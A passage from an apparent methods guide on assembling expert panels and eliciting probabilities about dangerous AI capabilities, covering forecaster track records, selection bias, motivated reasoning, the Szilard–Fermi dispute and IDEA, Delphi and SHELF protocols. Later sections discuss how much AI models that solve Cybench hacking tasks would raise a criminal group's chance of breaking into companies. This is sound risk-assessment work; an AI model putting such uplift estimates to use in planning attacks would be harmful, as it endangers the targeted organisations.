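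The written reasons behind LEAP's forecasts show how panels treat information from an interested party. In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind said that his company was near a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which turned out to be Navier–Stokes, and might have it in 12 to 18 months. Experts who gave high probabilities often cited his statement. Those who gave low ones mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk, and one quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who thought AI was very far from saying anything serious about such problems. OpenAI, a rival, announced a solution 20 months after the DeepMind statement, only slightly later than he had suggested. Other company leaders' predictions have failed, such as Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably surpass any single human by the end of 2025. A panel therefore can't simply adopt what executives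 say, but it can ask what they have seen that others haven't.

One group did foresee much of the progress in 2025. The website AI Digest recruited the group's 421 members, largely through its newsletter and social media. Most of those who had worked in AI had done so for five years or less, and half of the group expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results. The group's median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Todd made his forecast as a LEAP panellist about six months after theirs. He predicted 32% for the end of *2026*, and he was more optimistic than most of that panel.

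But this group's accuracy about AI progress in general did not extend to what AI would allow people to do, which matters most to an organiser interested in danger. It expected models to score 62% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, and they reached 82%. It gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and OpenAI did. Many respondents had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help, the same mistake that virologists and superforecasters made about a laboratory trial described later. Some had also assumed that companies would be reluctant to publish alarming scores.

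These errors are all in the same direction, but they are not independent. Todd attributes many of his to being unsure whether the faster pace that began in 2024 would last, which it did. A panel that misjudges the overall speed of progress will be wrong about mathematics, coding and hacking at once.

### Does profession predict the answer?

Estimates differed less between professional groups than one would expect. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers on every question with a clear direction of progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The groups were fairly small, and only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the finding is weak evidence about staff who work on the most capable models.

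An organiser who invites superforecasters as the panel's sceptics may find that they are no longer more sceptical than the experts. Superforecasters gave forecasts statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of cases, and expected less progress in most of the rest. By the spring of 2026, that gap had closed or reversed on some questions. The median superforecaster expected models to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, and the median expert expected this by 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median probability that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public.

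### Trusting whoever was right last time

The 2022 tournament provided no support, on long-run questions, for choosing panellists by their recent scores regardless of profession, an idea it was partly designed to test. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so keeping only the most accurate people would not have shifted the panel's estimates of those risks in any clear direction.

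One possible reason is that 38 questions, only some of them about AI, are too few to separate skill from luck. Another is that people can agree about the near future and still disagree about what it will lead to. Suppose two experts both predict that next year's best model will solve 80% of a set of hacking challenges. One thinks this makes a serious attack likely, and the other thinks defenders will use the same model to fix their systems first. Their predictions about the challenges will get the same score, so the score can't help us decide whom to believe about the attack. Epoch AI found something similar in the AI Digest survey, where people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later did about equally well on the 2025 questions.

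Recent forecasting scores in AI also favor people who habitually expect technology to move fast, because AI has progressed faster over the past two years than almost anyone expected. The same habit would have put them near the bottom in forecasts about hydrogen.

A forecasting track record is useful when its questions resemble the one the panel will answer. Someone who has accurately forecast the results of a dozen hacking tests is a good choice to forecast the next one. For risks decades away, it makes more sense to choose people for the quality and variety of their arguments. Weighting experts by measured accuracy is a separate step, covered with the methods for combining estimates.

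### Who says yes

People who agree to take part can differ from those who decline, and this difference can affect the results more than anything else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, using a version of the extinction question that Grace and colleagues had put to AI researchers. The researchers' median was 5%, while the audience's median before the event was about 50%. The wording, the answer format and two years of AI progress account for some of the gap, but the audience was also not a random sample, because its members had chosen to attend an event about AI catastrophe.

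Inviting people from a list reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers answered their 2023 survey at similar rates. LEAP's response rates were less even. Of the 1,640 industry employees on its full list, 57 (3.5%) completed a survey, compared with 8% to 11% in the other three professions. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement in which concern about AI catastrophe is common, made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues defined such ties broadly enough to include anyone whose work focuses on AI safety.

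Reweighting, a standard method in opinion polling, corrects for groups that are under-represented among respondents. If a group makes up 18% of the target population but 8% of the respondents, each respondent from that group counts as 18 ÷ 8 = 2.25 people. Reweighting left LEAP's main results almost unchanged, which suggests that the imbalance mattered little for the questions in those surveys, but few of those questions concerned dangerous capabilities. Reweighting also assumes that the laboratory employees who answered think like those who did not. In a panel of 25, 8% is two people, and if both joined because they were unusually worried, reweighting would make the results less representative.

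Experts also drop out of repeated surveys. The number completing LEAP fell by 23% between the first survey and the second, then by 4% before the third. Organisers who want to survey the same people again should expect most of the losses early and recruit extra members at the start.

### Size, mix and interests

The median of a very small panel depends too much on which experts happen to be picked. On LEAP's Millennium Prize question, a quarter of the experts answered 10% or less and a quarter answered 50% or more. A panel of five drawn at random from those experts would have about a one in five chance of a median in one of those two ranges. With thirteen, the chance falls to about one in twenty.

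Once a panel has a dozen or so members, adding more of the same kind of person improves its estimate little. Suppose each member's estimate contains a random error of typically *s* percentage points, plus a bias of *b* points that all members share. The typical error of the average of *n* members is √(*b*² + *s*²/*n*). With *s* at 20 and *b* at 10, it is 22 points for one person, 11.5 for twelve and 10.2 for a hundred. If half of the twelve instead lean 10 points too high and the other half 6 points too low, the average bias falls to 2 and the error to about 6, well below that of the uniform panel of a hundred. Biases cancel only when they run in opposite directions, and in 2022 experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. Organisers should therefore look for people who disagree about the answer, as well as people with different jobs.

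For the network question, a reasonable panel of thirteen might have four security specialists, four researchers who build or test AI agents, two employees of AI companies and three superforecasters. At least two members should be on record as expecting rapid progress, and at least two as doubting it. Asking existing members for recommendations is a quick way to recruit, and LEAP gained 172 invitees that way, but people tend to recommend colleagues who share their views. If the developer's staff have too much at stake, the organiser can ask them to brief the panel on what they have seen and leave the estimating to others.

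The organiser should keep a list of everyone invited, with their profession, any known position on the question and, if they declined, their reason. It also helps to ask those who decline for a single probability estimate, which takes them a minute. If the company employees who declined say 60% and the two who joined say 15%, readers need to know about the difference.

Each panellist should declare their interests before seeing the questions. The declaration should cover employment, shares, consulting fees and research grants, as well as public predictions, because panellists also have an interest in not being proved wrong. For example, Todd published an article in March 2025, five months before he joined LEAP, arguing that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. The declarations are most useful if the organiser stores them with the estimates, because anyone can then recalculate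 the result without the developer's shareholders, or without the people whose grants depend on the threat, and see how much it changes.

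## How preferences and fears distort estimates

An organiser may know that a panellist owns shares in the developer without knowing whether the shares have affected the estimate. People with a stake in an answer often know the subject well, and they may be right. Knowing how a motive could distort an estimate makes it easier to find out whether it has.

### From a motive to a number

In motivated reasoning, wanting or fearing a conclusion affects how a person seeks and weighs evidence. The psychologist Ziva Kunda reviewed the research on it in 1990. Krizan and Windschitl, in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (2007), summarise some of her examples: people rated a test as less valid after doing badly on it, and found a research claim less convincing when it meant bad news for them. Kunda also pointed out that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can put together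 a reasonable case for it from the information they have.

Experts can easily find reasons in the evidence about dangerous capabilities to believe what they want to believe. Suppose an engineer hopes that her company's next model is safe to release. When she reads that a similar model broke into a simulated network, she points out that nobody was defending the network. When she reads that another model failed, she doesn't ask how hard the testers tried to make it succeed. Because her objection to the first report is sound, she doesn't notice that she examined the second less critically. She could catch this bias by asking whether she would accept each report's method if it had produced the opposite result.

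A person may also guess toward the answer they want when the evidence leaves the question open. People often know when they are guessing, so they have a fair chance of noticing this bias.

Experts may knowingly misstate their estimates. An expert who believes the probability is 5% may say 20% to make sure the company takes precautions, or 1% to avoid delaying a launch, and is unlikely to admit this to the organiser.

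Self-selection can bias a whole panel even if nobody distorts the evidence. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, argues that people who are too pessimistic about catastrophes are more likely to study them, and so to become the experts whom organisers invite. Optimists may likewise be more likely to join AI companies. Introspection does little to reveal this bias, because panellists had it before they became experts. At most, they can recall what they believed before they entered the field.

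### What the experiments found

People who want an outcome also tend to expect it. Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. But knowing a candidate's strengths could make someone both support the candidate and expect a victory. To show desirability bias, in which people judge outcomes more likely *because* they want them, researchers have to assign which outcome each participant wants.

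Most of them have done so with cards. The experimenter tells participants how many cards in a deck carry a mark, says that drawing a marked card will win or lose them money, and asks what they expect. Krizan and Windschitl combined these experiments with a handful on more realistic events, such as contests between other people:

| Event | What participants gave | Participants | Effect of wanting the outcome |
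|---|---|---|---|
| Games of chance | A yes-or-no prediction | 841 | Odds of predicting it 2.26 times as high |
| Games of chance | A probability or confidence rating | 286 | 0.01 standard deviations |
| Realistic events | A probability | 409 | 0.20 standard deviations |

An odds ratio of 2.26 is large enough that someone who would predict an unwelcome card 40% of the time would predict it about 60% of the time if it paid money. But when researchers asked for probabilities in the same kind of game, they found no effect. For realistic events the effect was small, at 0.20 standard deviations, which is 4 percentage points if people's estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points.

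Even that small effect is uncertain, because it comes from five experiments with very mixed results and leaves out two others that found nothing significant but weren't reported in enough detail to include. In one of the five, which fits Kunda's account well, students learned whose victory in a ten-round estimation game would earn them $15, then judged a contestant's chances. The prize influenced their judgements only if they had also heard that this contestant had won the opening round, and they stayed neutral when they had no evidence to interpret.

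*The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) compared several explanations for why yes-or-no answers are so much easier to sway. Wanting an outcome might make the evidence for it look stronger, or lower the amount of evidence people need before they say yes. People might also judge the odds realistically but, because the draw is unknowable, guess the outcome they want, which is called biased guessing. To rule out unintended hints from the experimenter, a computer told 15 students what each card was worth, so that the experimenter across the table didn't know. The students made predictions for 30 decks, earning 25 cents for each correct one, and the bias still appeared. Four further experiments varied the kind of event and the kind of answer, and the results favoured biased guessing.

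Later studies used sport instead of cards. In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues assigned 269 students to one of two basketball teams by coin toss and promised them a candy bar if their team won. The students watched video of a close game, which stopped with ten seconds left. Some then predicted the winner, while others said which team was more likely to win. Both groups chose between the same two teams, but 75.4% of those making predictions picked their own team, compared with 48.9% of those judging likelihood. The difference came almost entirely from students whose team was a point behind. Among them, 74% of those asked for a prediction said their team would win, but only 31% of those asked about likelihood said it was more likely to win.

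Asking people to predict an outcome and asking them for its chances are logically the same question. Park and colleagues believe people think a request for a prediction leaves more room for a hunch, and a separate survey of 101 people modestly supported this. Experts can also give conflicting answers to the two questions. In a study of oil exploration that Park and colleagues cite, many industry specialists predicted that a well would succeed while putting its chances below 30%.

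The question for a panel on AI should be "How likely is it that the model has crossed the threshold?" rather than "Has it crossed the threshold?" Whoever makes the decision can then choose the probability at which to act.

Motives could still distort experts' probabilities. The participants were mostly students with a few dollars or a candy bar at stake, and they usually learned the outcome quickly. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people curb wishful thinking when they expect someone to check the answer. A panellist who says in 2026 that an AI-assisted attack is unlikely by 2040 may have a career at stake and won't face a check for years.

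Evidence from real panels is less reassuring. *Desirability bias in foresight* (Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht, 2011) analysed six Delphi studies, in which panellists give estimates over several rounds and see a summary of the others' answers in between. Panellists gave higher probabilities to developments they considered desirable than to neutral ones, and lower probabilities to undesirable ones. The gap shrank over the rounds but did not always disappear. These results are also harder to interpret, because the panellists' preferences were not assigned at random. People work to bring about developments they want, so some of these may really have been more likely.

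### Impatience and blame

Some distortions come from how others will reward or punish the forecaster. The Zero Energy question could have resolved yes on any day, but no only on 31 December. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that this difference in timing gives an impatient forecaster a reason to exaggerate the probability of yes. If organisers score each forecast as soon as they know the outcome, a high forecast can receive a good score early, but a low one can do so only at the end.

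Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in the first half of the period and a 10% chance in the second, and values an early reward 50% more than a late one. Under squared-error scoring, the forecaster does best by reporting

(0.30 + 0.20 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.20 × 0.5) = 0.36

even though the honest answer is 30%.

Hoga and Lehmann looked for this pattern on Metaculus, where the rewards are mostly reputational. Events given a 25% chance happened 23.2% of the time if they could only resolve on a set date, as elections do, but only 17.1% of the time if they could happen early. The difference remained when they compared the two kinds of event within each of 202 forecasters and balanced the topics. On questions that asked whether something would *not* happen, forecasts were too low, which they take as a sign of impatience. But a forecaster who expects too much to happen would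 make the same errors, so the cause is uncertain. Even so, scoring everyone on the closing date is an easy remedy for impatience. Most panels forecasting AI have expected too little progress, so impatience is not the main problem there.

Blame can inflate an estimate in the same way. Hoga and Lehmann suggest that experts overstate risks partly because people punish an unforeseen failure more harshly than a needless warning. If an expert believes the probability of a disaster is 10%, but an error counts three times as heavily when the disaster happens, the same arithmetic makes 25% the best answer: 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.90). An expert whose employer punishes false alarms more than missed dangers has the opposite incentive. A decision-maker can be just as cautious with an honest 10% as with a "conservative" 25%, by taking precautions at a lower probability.

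### Szilard and Fermi, 1939

The word "conservative" caused the same confusion at the start of the nuclear age. In January 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard learned that a uranium nucleus splits when it absorbs a neutron. If the split released more neutrons, they could split other nuclei in a chain reaction, and someone might build a bomb. According to his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, a colleague at Columbia University, to tell Enrico Fermi that physicists ought to keep the matter secret. Rabi did so and reported that Fermi had said "Nuts!" in reply.

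The two went to ask Fermi why. He said there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction. Rabi asked what that meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that this was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it".

Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. Because Fermi's rule was about what to claim and Szilard's was about what to do, they could have agreed on a probability of ten per cent and still argued. They probably disagreed on the probability too, since Szilard thought it very likely that neutrons would come out. Nobody could tell how much of the dispute was about physics until Rabi asked for a figure.

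The dialogue comes from Szilard's memory. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructs the wider dispute from letters and interviews, and the letters are consistent with Szilard's account. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris, to raise the idea of secrecy. Fermi also wrote to Joliot two days later but didn't mention secrecy.

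On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons. The Columbia physicists estimated that each split released about two, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. The true figure is about 2.5. Herbert Anderson, who had worked with Fermi at Columbia, was on the team that achieved the first self-sustaining reaction on 2 December 1942.

Fermi had a motive to doubt that a dangerous chain reaction was possible, because it would have been a reason to give up open publication, which he believed was basic to scientific morality. But he also had a physical reason for doubt, since a splitting nucleus seemed unlikely to release enough neutrons. Events with a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten, so the outcome alone doesn't show that his 10% estimate was biased. Szilard had motives too. He feared a German bomb, and he had patented the idea of a chain reaction. Yet in December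 1938, after his experiments failed, he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent. He changed his mind when he heard about fission, which was good evidence that a chain reaction might be possible.

Fermi, Niels Bohr and the French team all thought a bomb was unlikely for many years to come. Weart judges them entirely correct about the kind of bomb physicists then had in mind, which needed tons of natural uranium. But they had missed the routes through a rare form of uranium and through plutonium, which nobody had yet discovered.

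People who worry about AI now retell the story. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents "Nuts!" as Fermi's answer to whether chain reactions were "the real deal". In Szilard's own account, Fermi was replying to a message that also asked for secrecy, so he may have been rejecting the secrecy as much as the physics. The story is also famous because Szilard's alarm turned out to be justified. In 1935 he had also urged British physicists to keep quiet about mechanisms that could not have worked, but people retell that episode less often.

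### Who gains from which answer

An AI developer can have reasons to overstate or understate what its models can do. Impressive capabilities attract customers and investors, but admitting that a model has crossed a danger threshold can bring delays, expensive safeguards and attention from regulators. Anthropic stated in a filing that investors read that it had met its research-acceleration threshold, which could have made the company look both more valuable and more dangerous.

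Safety researchers may lean towards alarm, because they will feel responsible if they miss a danger. But an outside evaluator who needs a developer's permission to test its models may hesitate to publish an alarming number about them. Sceptics who have said for years that machines can't do something have a reputation to defend. Each time a model passes a test, they can say the test was too easy, which will sometimes be true.

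Liking or disliking AI can also affect an estimate, even when the expert has nothing at stake. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite research in which people's feelings about a hazard influenced how they judged its consequences, so that the more benefit they saw in it, the less harm they saw. An enthusiast may therefore expect a model to be excellent at writing software but poor at breaking into it, although the two tasks need many of the same skills.

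None of this shows that any particular person is biased. The law professor Dan Kahan, interviewed in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, warns that it is circular to conclude that someone holds a belief because it is useful to them when its usefulness is the only evidence. Dismissing people for their motives can also be a mistake, as it was for the forecasters who ignored the Google DeepMind chief's remark about a Millennium Prize Problem.

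### Bias or honest disagreement?

Apparent motivated reasoning may be sound reasoning from a different starting point. Hahn and Harris argue in *What Does It Mean to be Biased* (2014) that researchers should compare people's reasoning with a formal model of how to update beliefs, because researchers' intuitions about what an unbiased person would do can be wrong.

Suppose Expert A thinks there is a 90% chance that a model can carry out a certain attack, and Expert B thinks there is a 10% chance. Both think a new test is 80% likely to be sound, meaning it always gives the right answer, and 20% likely to be worthless, meaning it gives yes or no at random. The test result is yes. B had given this result an 18% chance, 8% from a sound test and 10% from a worthless one. B's trust in the test should therefore fall from 80% to 8/18, or 44%, while A's should rise to 88%.

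B trusted the test an hour ago and now doubts it purely because of its result. Probability theory requires this, even though it looks like bias. It also requires B to raise their estimate of the chance that the model can carry out the attack from 10% to 50%. A sceptic who finds fault with the test and doesn't change their estimate at all can't justify that in the same way.

Organisers can rarely see inside a panellist's reasoning like this, but they can look for patterns in the errors. One way is to use seed questions, which are questions from the experts' field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Suppose a panel forecasts the scores of a model on twenty unpublished tests. Ten measure useful skills, such as fixing software, and ten measure dangerous ones, such as breaking into networks. The table gives each group's average error (forecast minus result, in percentage points)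 in an invented case:

| Group | Useful skills | Dangerous skills | Dangerous minus useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | −8 | −7 | +1 |
| Developer's staff | +3 | −12 | −15 |
| Safety researchers | −6 | +5 | +11 |

The superforecasters underestimated the model on both kinds of test, so they probably expect AI to progress more slowly than it does, whatever it is used for. The staff overestimated the skills they want to sell and underestimated the ones that could delay a release. The safety researchers' errors average almost zero, so an organiser who looked only at that average would think them the least biased group on the panel.

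Twenty tests, ten of each kind, are still too few to be confident in these gaps. If a group's error typically varies by 20 points from one test to the next, the standard error of each figure in the last column is √(20²/10 + 20²/10), or about 9 points. The staff's gap of 15 is suggestive, but the researchers' gap of 11 could easily be chance. Forty tests of each kind would halve the standard error.

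Before collecting forecasts, organisers also need to ask panellists which result they want, because a job title isn't enough to tell. A safety researcher may dread a model's high score on a hacking test but expect it to help their next grant application, so it's worth asking separately which result they would be glad to see and which would help their work.

Pessimism that extends to unrelated risks is another warning sign. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants estimated the chance that a natural disaster such as an asteroid or a supervolcano would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Clancy reports that the third of participants most worried about AI put the chance at 0.14% and the least worried third put it at 0.01%, although AI has no obvious connection to such disasters. Clancy attributes the difference to self-selection among the experts, and adds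 that their work rarely corrects their pessimism, whereas superforecasters lose points for being overoptimistic.

This suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Both figures are close to zero, and people estimate very small probabilities erratically. Selection may also affect superforecasters, because someone who habitually bets against dramatic change will do well in tournaments where little changes. Superforecasters later underestimated AI more than the experts did. Clancy also cites a project in which futurists and biosecurity experts forecast biological attacks for 2013 to 2022. The midpoints of their estimates add up to 2.75 attacks, and apparently one took place. But if 2.75 was the right expectation and the attacks were independent, one or none would still occur about 24% of the time.

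A panel can check for general pessimism by also asking its members to estimate a few unrelated risks with well-measured rates, such as a major earthquake in a named region. A panellist who overestimates those as well is probably pessimistic in general. If a panellist gets them right and is alarmed only about AI, their reasons for alarm deserve consideration on their merits.

To detect deliberate misstatement, organisers can randomly vary the survey's stated purpose. They might tell half of the respondents that the answers will inform a decision about releasing a model, and the other half that the answers will help researchers study forecasting. The organisers must intend both uses, so that both statements are true. If the people told about the release decision give lower probabilities of danger, some of them are probably trying to influence it, or have thought about the question differently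 because of it. Honest disagreement can't explain the gap, because respondents were assigned to the two versions at random.

Like an experiment on wording, this test needs more people than most panels have. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between two groups of fifty has a standard error of 4 points, but for two groups of six it is nearly 12. A developer with hundreds of technical staff could run the test on them, but it would show only whether the stated purpose changed their answers, not which answers were closer to the truth.

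## Running the elicitation step by step

Suppose the organisers have recruited the thirteen-member panel described earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra has already solved the Zero Energy network, so the organisers now want an estimate for companies that defend themselves. If a criminal group used a system of that ability against 100 mid-sized companies, each with a security team on duty, how many would the group break into? The experts will disagree widely. A well-run session makes it more likely that they disagree because they know different things, rather than because they read the question differently or followed whoever spoke first.

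### A session from start to finish

About a week ahead, the organisers send every panellist the same evidence pack. It contains the exact question, the relevant test results with the conditions of each test, any base rates, and short arguments for a high and a low answer. Without it, two experts may disagree only because one has read the AI Security Institute's report and the other has read a newspaper's summary of it. The organisers should leave out their own guesses, because panellists can anchor on any number in the pack.

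One small experiment tested how well an expert resists such numbers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, changed three estimates in a description of a ransomware attack and rewrote the reasons to match. A cybersecurity expert then reviewed it, having been warned that some values might be false. The expert suggested about 60% for an estimate that had been raised from 50% to 85%. For one cut from 90% to 25%, the expert doubted that this stage would stop many attackers. The expert said only that the third, raised from 70% to 90%, felt "a little high". The researchers concluded that the expert was closer to the original value each time, though the last comment is weak evidence of this. An expert who had not been warned might have objected less.

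The session opens with practice, since many specialists have never expressed their uncertainty as numbers. Panellists answer ten questions with known answers, each time giving a range that they are 80% sure contains the truth, and then count how many of their ranges contained it. Someone who scores only five should probably give wider ranges, because a calibrated person would score five or lower about 3% of the time. A score of six is weaker evidence, since a calibrated person would score six or lower about 12% of the time. Practice also shows which panellists have misunderstood the form.

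The panel then agrees on what the real question means, such as how long the criminal group has, and the facilitator writes down each answer for everyone. *Risk and expert judgment*, Burgman's slides on running expert panels, puts this step before the first estimate, when nobody yet has a number to defend.

Each panellist next makes an estimate in private and writes down the reasons. If the head of a well-known security firm announced "60" at the start, others would tend to adjust from 60. Panels usually agree on who their senior people are. In Burgman's workshops, experts' ratings of their own expertise correlated at 0.85 with their colleagues' ratings of them. But the person a panel considers most expert isn't necessarily accurate, and Burgman lists relying on such a person among the approaches that fail. The written reasons help the facilitator catch misreadings of the question. A panellist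 who writes that "they would get in eventually" may be imagining a year of attempts when the question allows a week.

The facilitator shows the panel all thirteen estimates and the reasons for them, without names. Someone who said 5 can see that two others said less than 10, and will find it easier to stand by a low estimate. People on a small panel may recognise each other's phrasing, so it's safer to paraphrase the reasons.

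The experts next discuss why their estimates differ. The facilitator can invite anyone to make the best case for a high answer, and then for a low one, so that nobody has to reveal their own estimate. Large groups tend to waste some members' knowledge, and one AI study described below kept its groups to five people or fewer. With that limit, a panel of thirteen would need three groups.

Finally, the panellists estimate again in private, and anyone who has changed their number says why. Privacy lets them change their minds without losing face, or keep their estimates without having to argue in public. The organisers should keep both sets of estimates. If most people moved towards the middle and gave no new reason, they may have been responding to social pressure.

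Ecologists have tested this routine by checking estimates against what later happened. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 participants in eight groups made estimates about 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. A group's pooled estimate was almost always more accurate than those of its individual members, and the discussion and second round improved the estimates further.

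### Asking for a range

People who have to give a range at a set confidence, such as 90%, usually make it too narrow. The IDEA protocol, whose name stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate, lets experts choose their own range and then asks how much they trust it. The question has four parts:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible value?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible value?
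3. Realistically, what is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Asking for the extremes first makes people think of reasons for both a low and a high answer before they settle on a best guess. If they gave their best guess first, they could anchor on it.

Suppose one panellist answers that the group would break into at least 10 of the 100 companies and at most 40, with a best guess of 20, and is 60% confident in that range. Another panellist gives the same three numbers with 90% confidence. Their ranges look identical but express different beliefs, so the organisers convert both to a common confidence, usually 80%. They multiply the distance from the best guess to each limit by the target confidence divided by the stated one. For the panellist who was 60% confident:

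Lower limit = 20 − (20 − 10) × 80/60 = 6.7

Upper limit = 20 + (40 − 20) × 80/60 = 46.7

This assumes that each extra point of confidence widens the range by the same amount. That would be true if the panellist thought all values on each side of the best guess were equally likely, up to some limit. Most people think extreme values are less likely than moderate ones, so the range has to widen more for each extra point. If this panellist's beliefs followed half a bell curve on each side, the multiplier would be 1.52 instead of 1.33, and the range would run from 4.8 to 50.5. The simple rule can also give impossible values. Someone who answers 5, 20 and 40 with 50% confidence gets a lower limit of −4, which the organisers have to raise to zero.

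The four-part format reduces overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested it in three small studies with health experts and ecologists. Once rescaled to 80% confidence, the experts' ranges contained the truth about 68% of the time, which was clearly better than in earlier studies of experts' ranges. In direct comparisons, the format also did better than asking for a range at a set confidence, though the size of the advantage was very uncertain.

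A single yes-or-no event, such as whether a named model will pass a named test by December, needs a different question format. In Burgman's slides, experts give only their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability. The model will either pass or fail, and neither result could show whether the "true" probability was inside the range.

### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts give estimates over repeated rounds, with anonymous feedback that includes the panel's reasons. The rounds continue until the estimates settle or the planned number is reached. In the classic form, the experts answer in writing and never meet. This keeps status from influencing the process and allows very large panels, but it is slow. According to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), a three-round study usually takes three to four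 months.

Delphi suits a broad survey of people who could never attend the same meeting. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk in three rounds. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if organisations carried on as they were. The 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% describes uncertainty about the panel's average, and individual experts could differ far more. "Catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to institutions. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different harms in mind, which a conversation might have revealed.

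IDEA, the protocol used in the session described above, adds that conversation. It is a modified Delphi with one discussion between two private estimates. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, explains how to run it. Panellists don't have to agree at the end, because the organisers combine the final estimates mathematically, using methods covered later. IDEA therefore suits a small panel with a few hours or weeks to spare, especially when the decision-maker needs to see how much the experts disagree.

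The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) aims for one agreed probability distribution, a curve showing how likely each possible value is. Experts first make private judgements. A facilitator then turns these into curves and leads a discussion of the differences. Finally, the group agrees on the curve that a rational, impartial observer would adopt after hearing the discussion. Experts can accept this curve without giving up their own opinions.

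SHELF works best for one or two very important quantities, when a risk model needs a single distribution and the organisers have a skilled facilitator and perhaps a full day. It is riskier when the panel splits into camps. If six panellists expect about 5 break-ins and seven expect about 50, a curve centred on 25 represents nobody's view. The facilitator could propose a curve with two peaks, but a persuasive speaker may bring the panel round to one camp's view first.

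### From a hacking test to a probability

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (March 2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues used IDEA to link AI benchmark scores to the chance that a cybercrime succeeds. In their scenario, a criminal group had already tricked its way into a large company's systems. Professional forecasters had estimated that such a group would succeed in developing and deploying malware 25% of the time without AI. The panel estimated how far access to an AI model would raise that figure.

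The researchers described the model's ability by naming the hardest task it could solve from the Cybench hacking test. They chose five tasks, which had taken the fastest human team between 7 minutes and 5½ hours. For each task, panellists had 7½ minutes to read about it and make an estimate, 5 minutes to discuss it and 2½ minutes to revise. The online workshop lasted two hours.

The researchers invited 20 experts, and 11 accepted. Two of them could not attend, and two more left after an hour. The other seven answered every question, but the researchers discarded answers from two who had misread the question, so only five people's estimates remained for the three hardest tasks.

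The panellists worked in two groups, which separated colleagues from the same organisation. The table shows each group's average estimate of the chance of success, calculated from the individual answers the researchers published.

| Fastest human team's time on the task | Group A, before discussion | Group A, after | Group B, before discussion | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30% | 28% | 42% | 27% |
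| 42 minutes | 43% | 42% | 27% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40% | 39% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 52% | 58% | 34% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70% | 72% | 38% | 38% |

The researchers concluded from the combined answers that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The second estimate became relevant by the end of that year, when the best models could solve most of Cybench.

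The two groups disagreed, which the average doesn't show. Group A argued that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that contest puzzles were a poor guide to real malware, which involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Lorenz and Fritz calculated that the groups' final averages differed by 16.6 percentage points across the five tasks.

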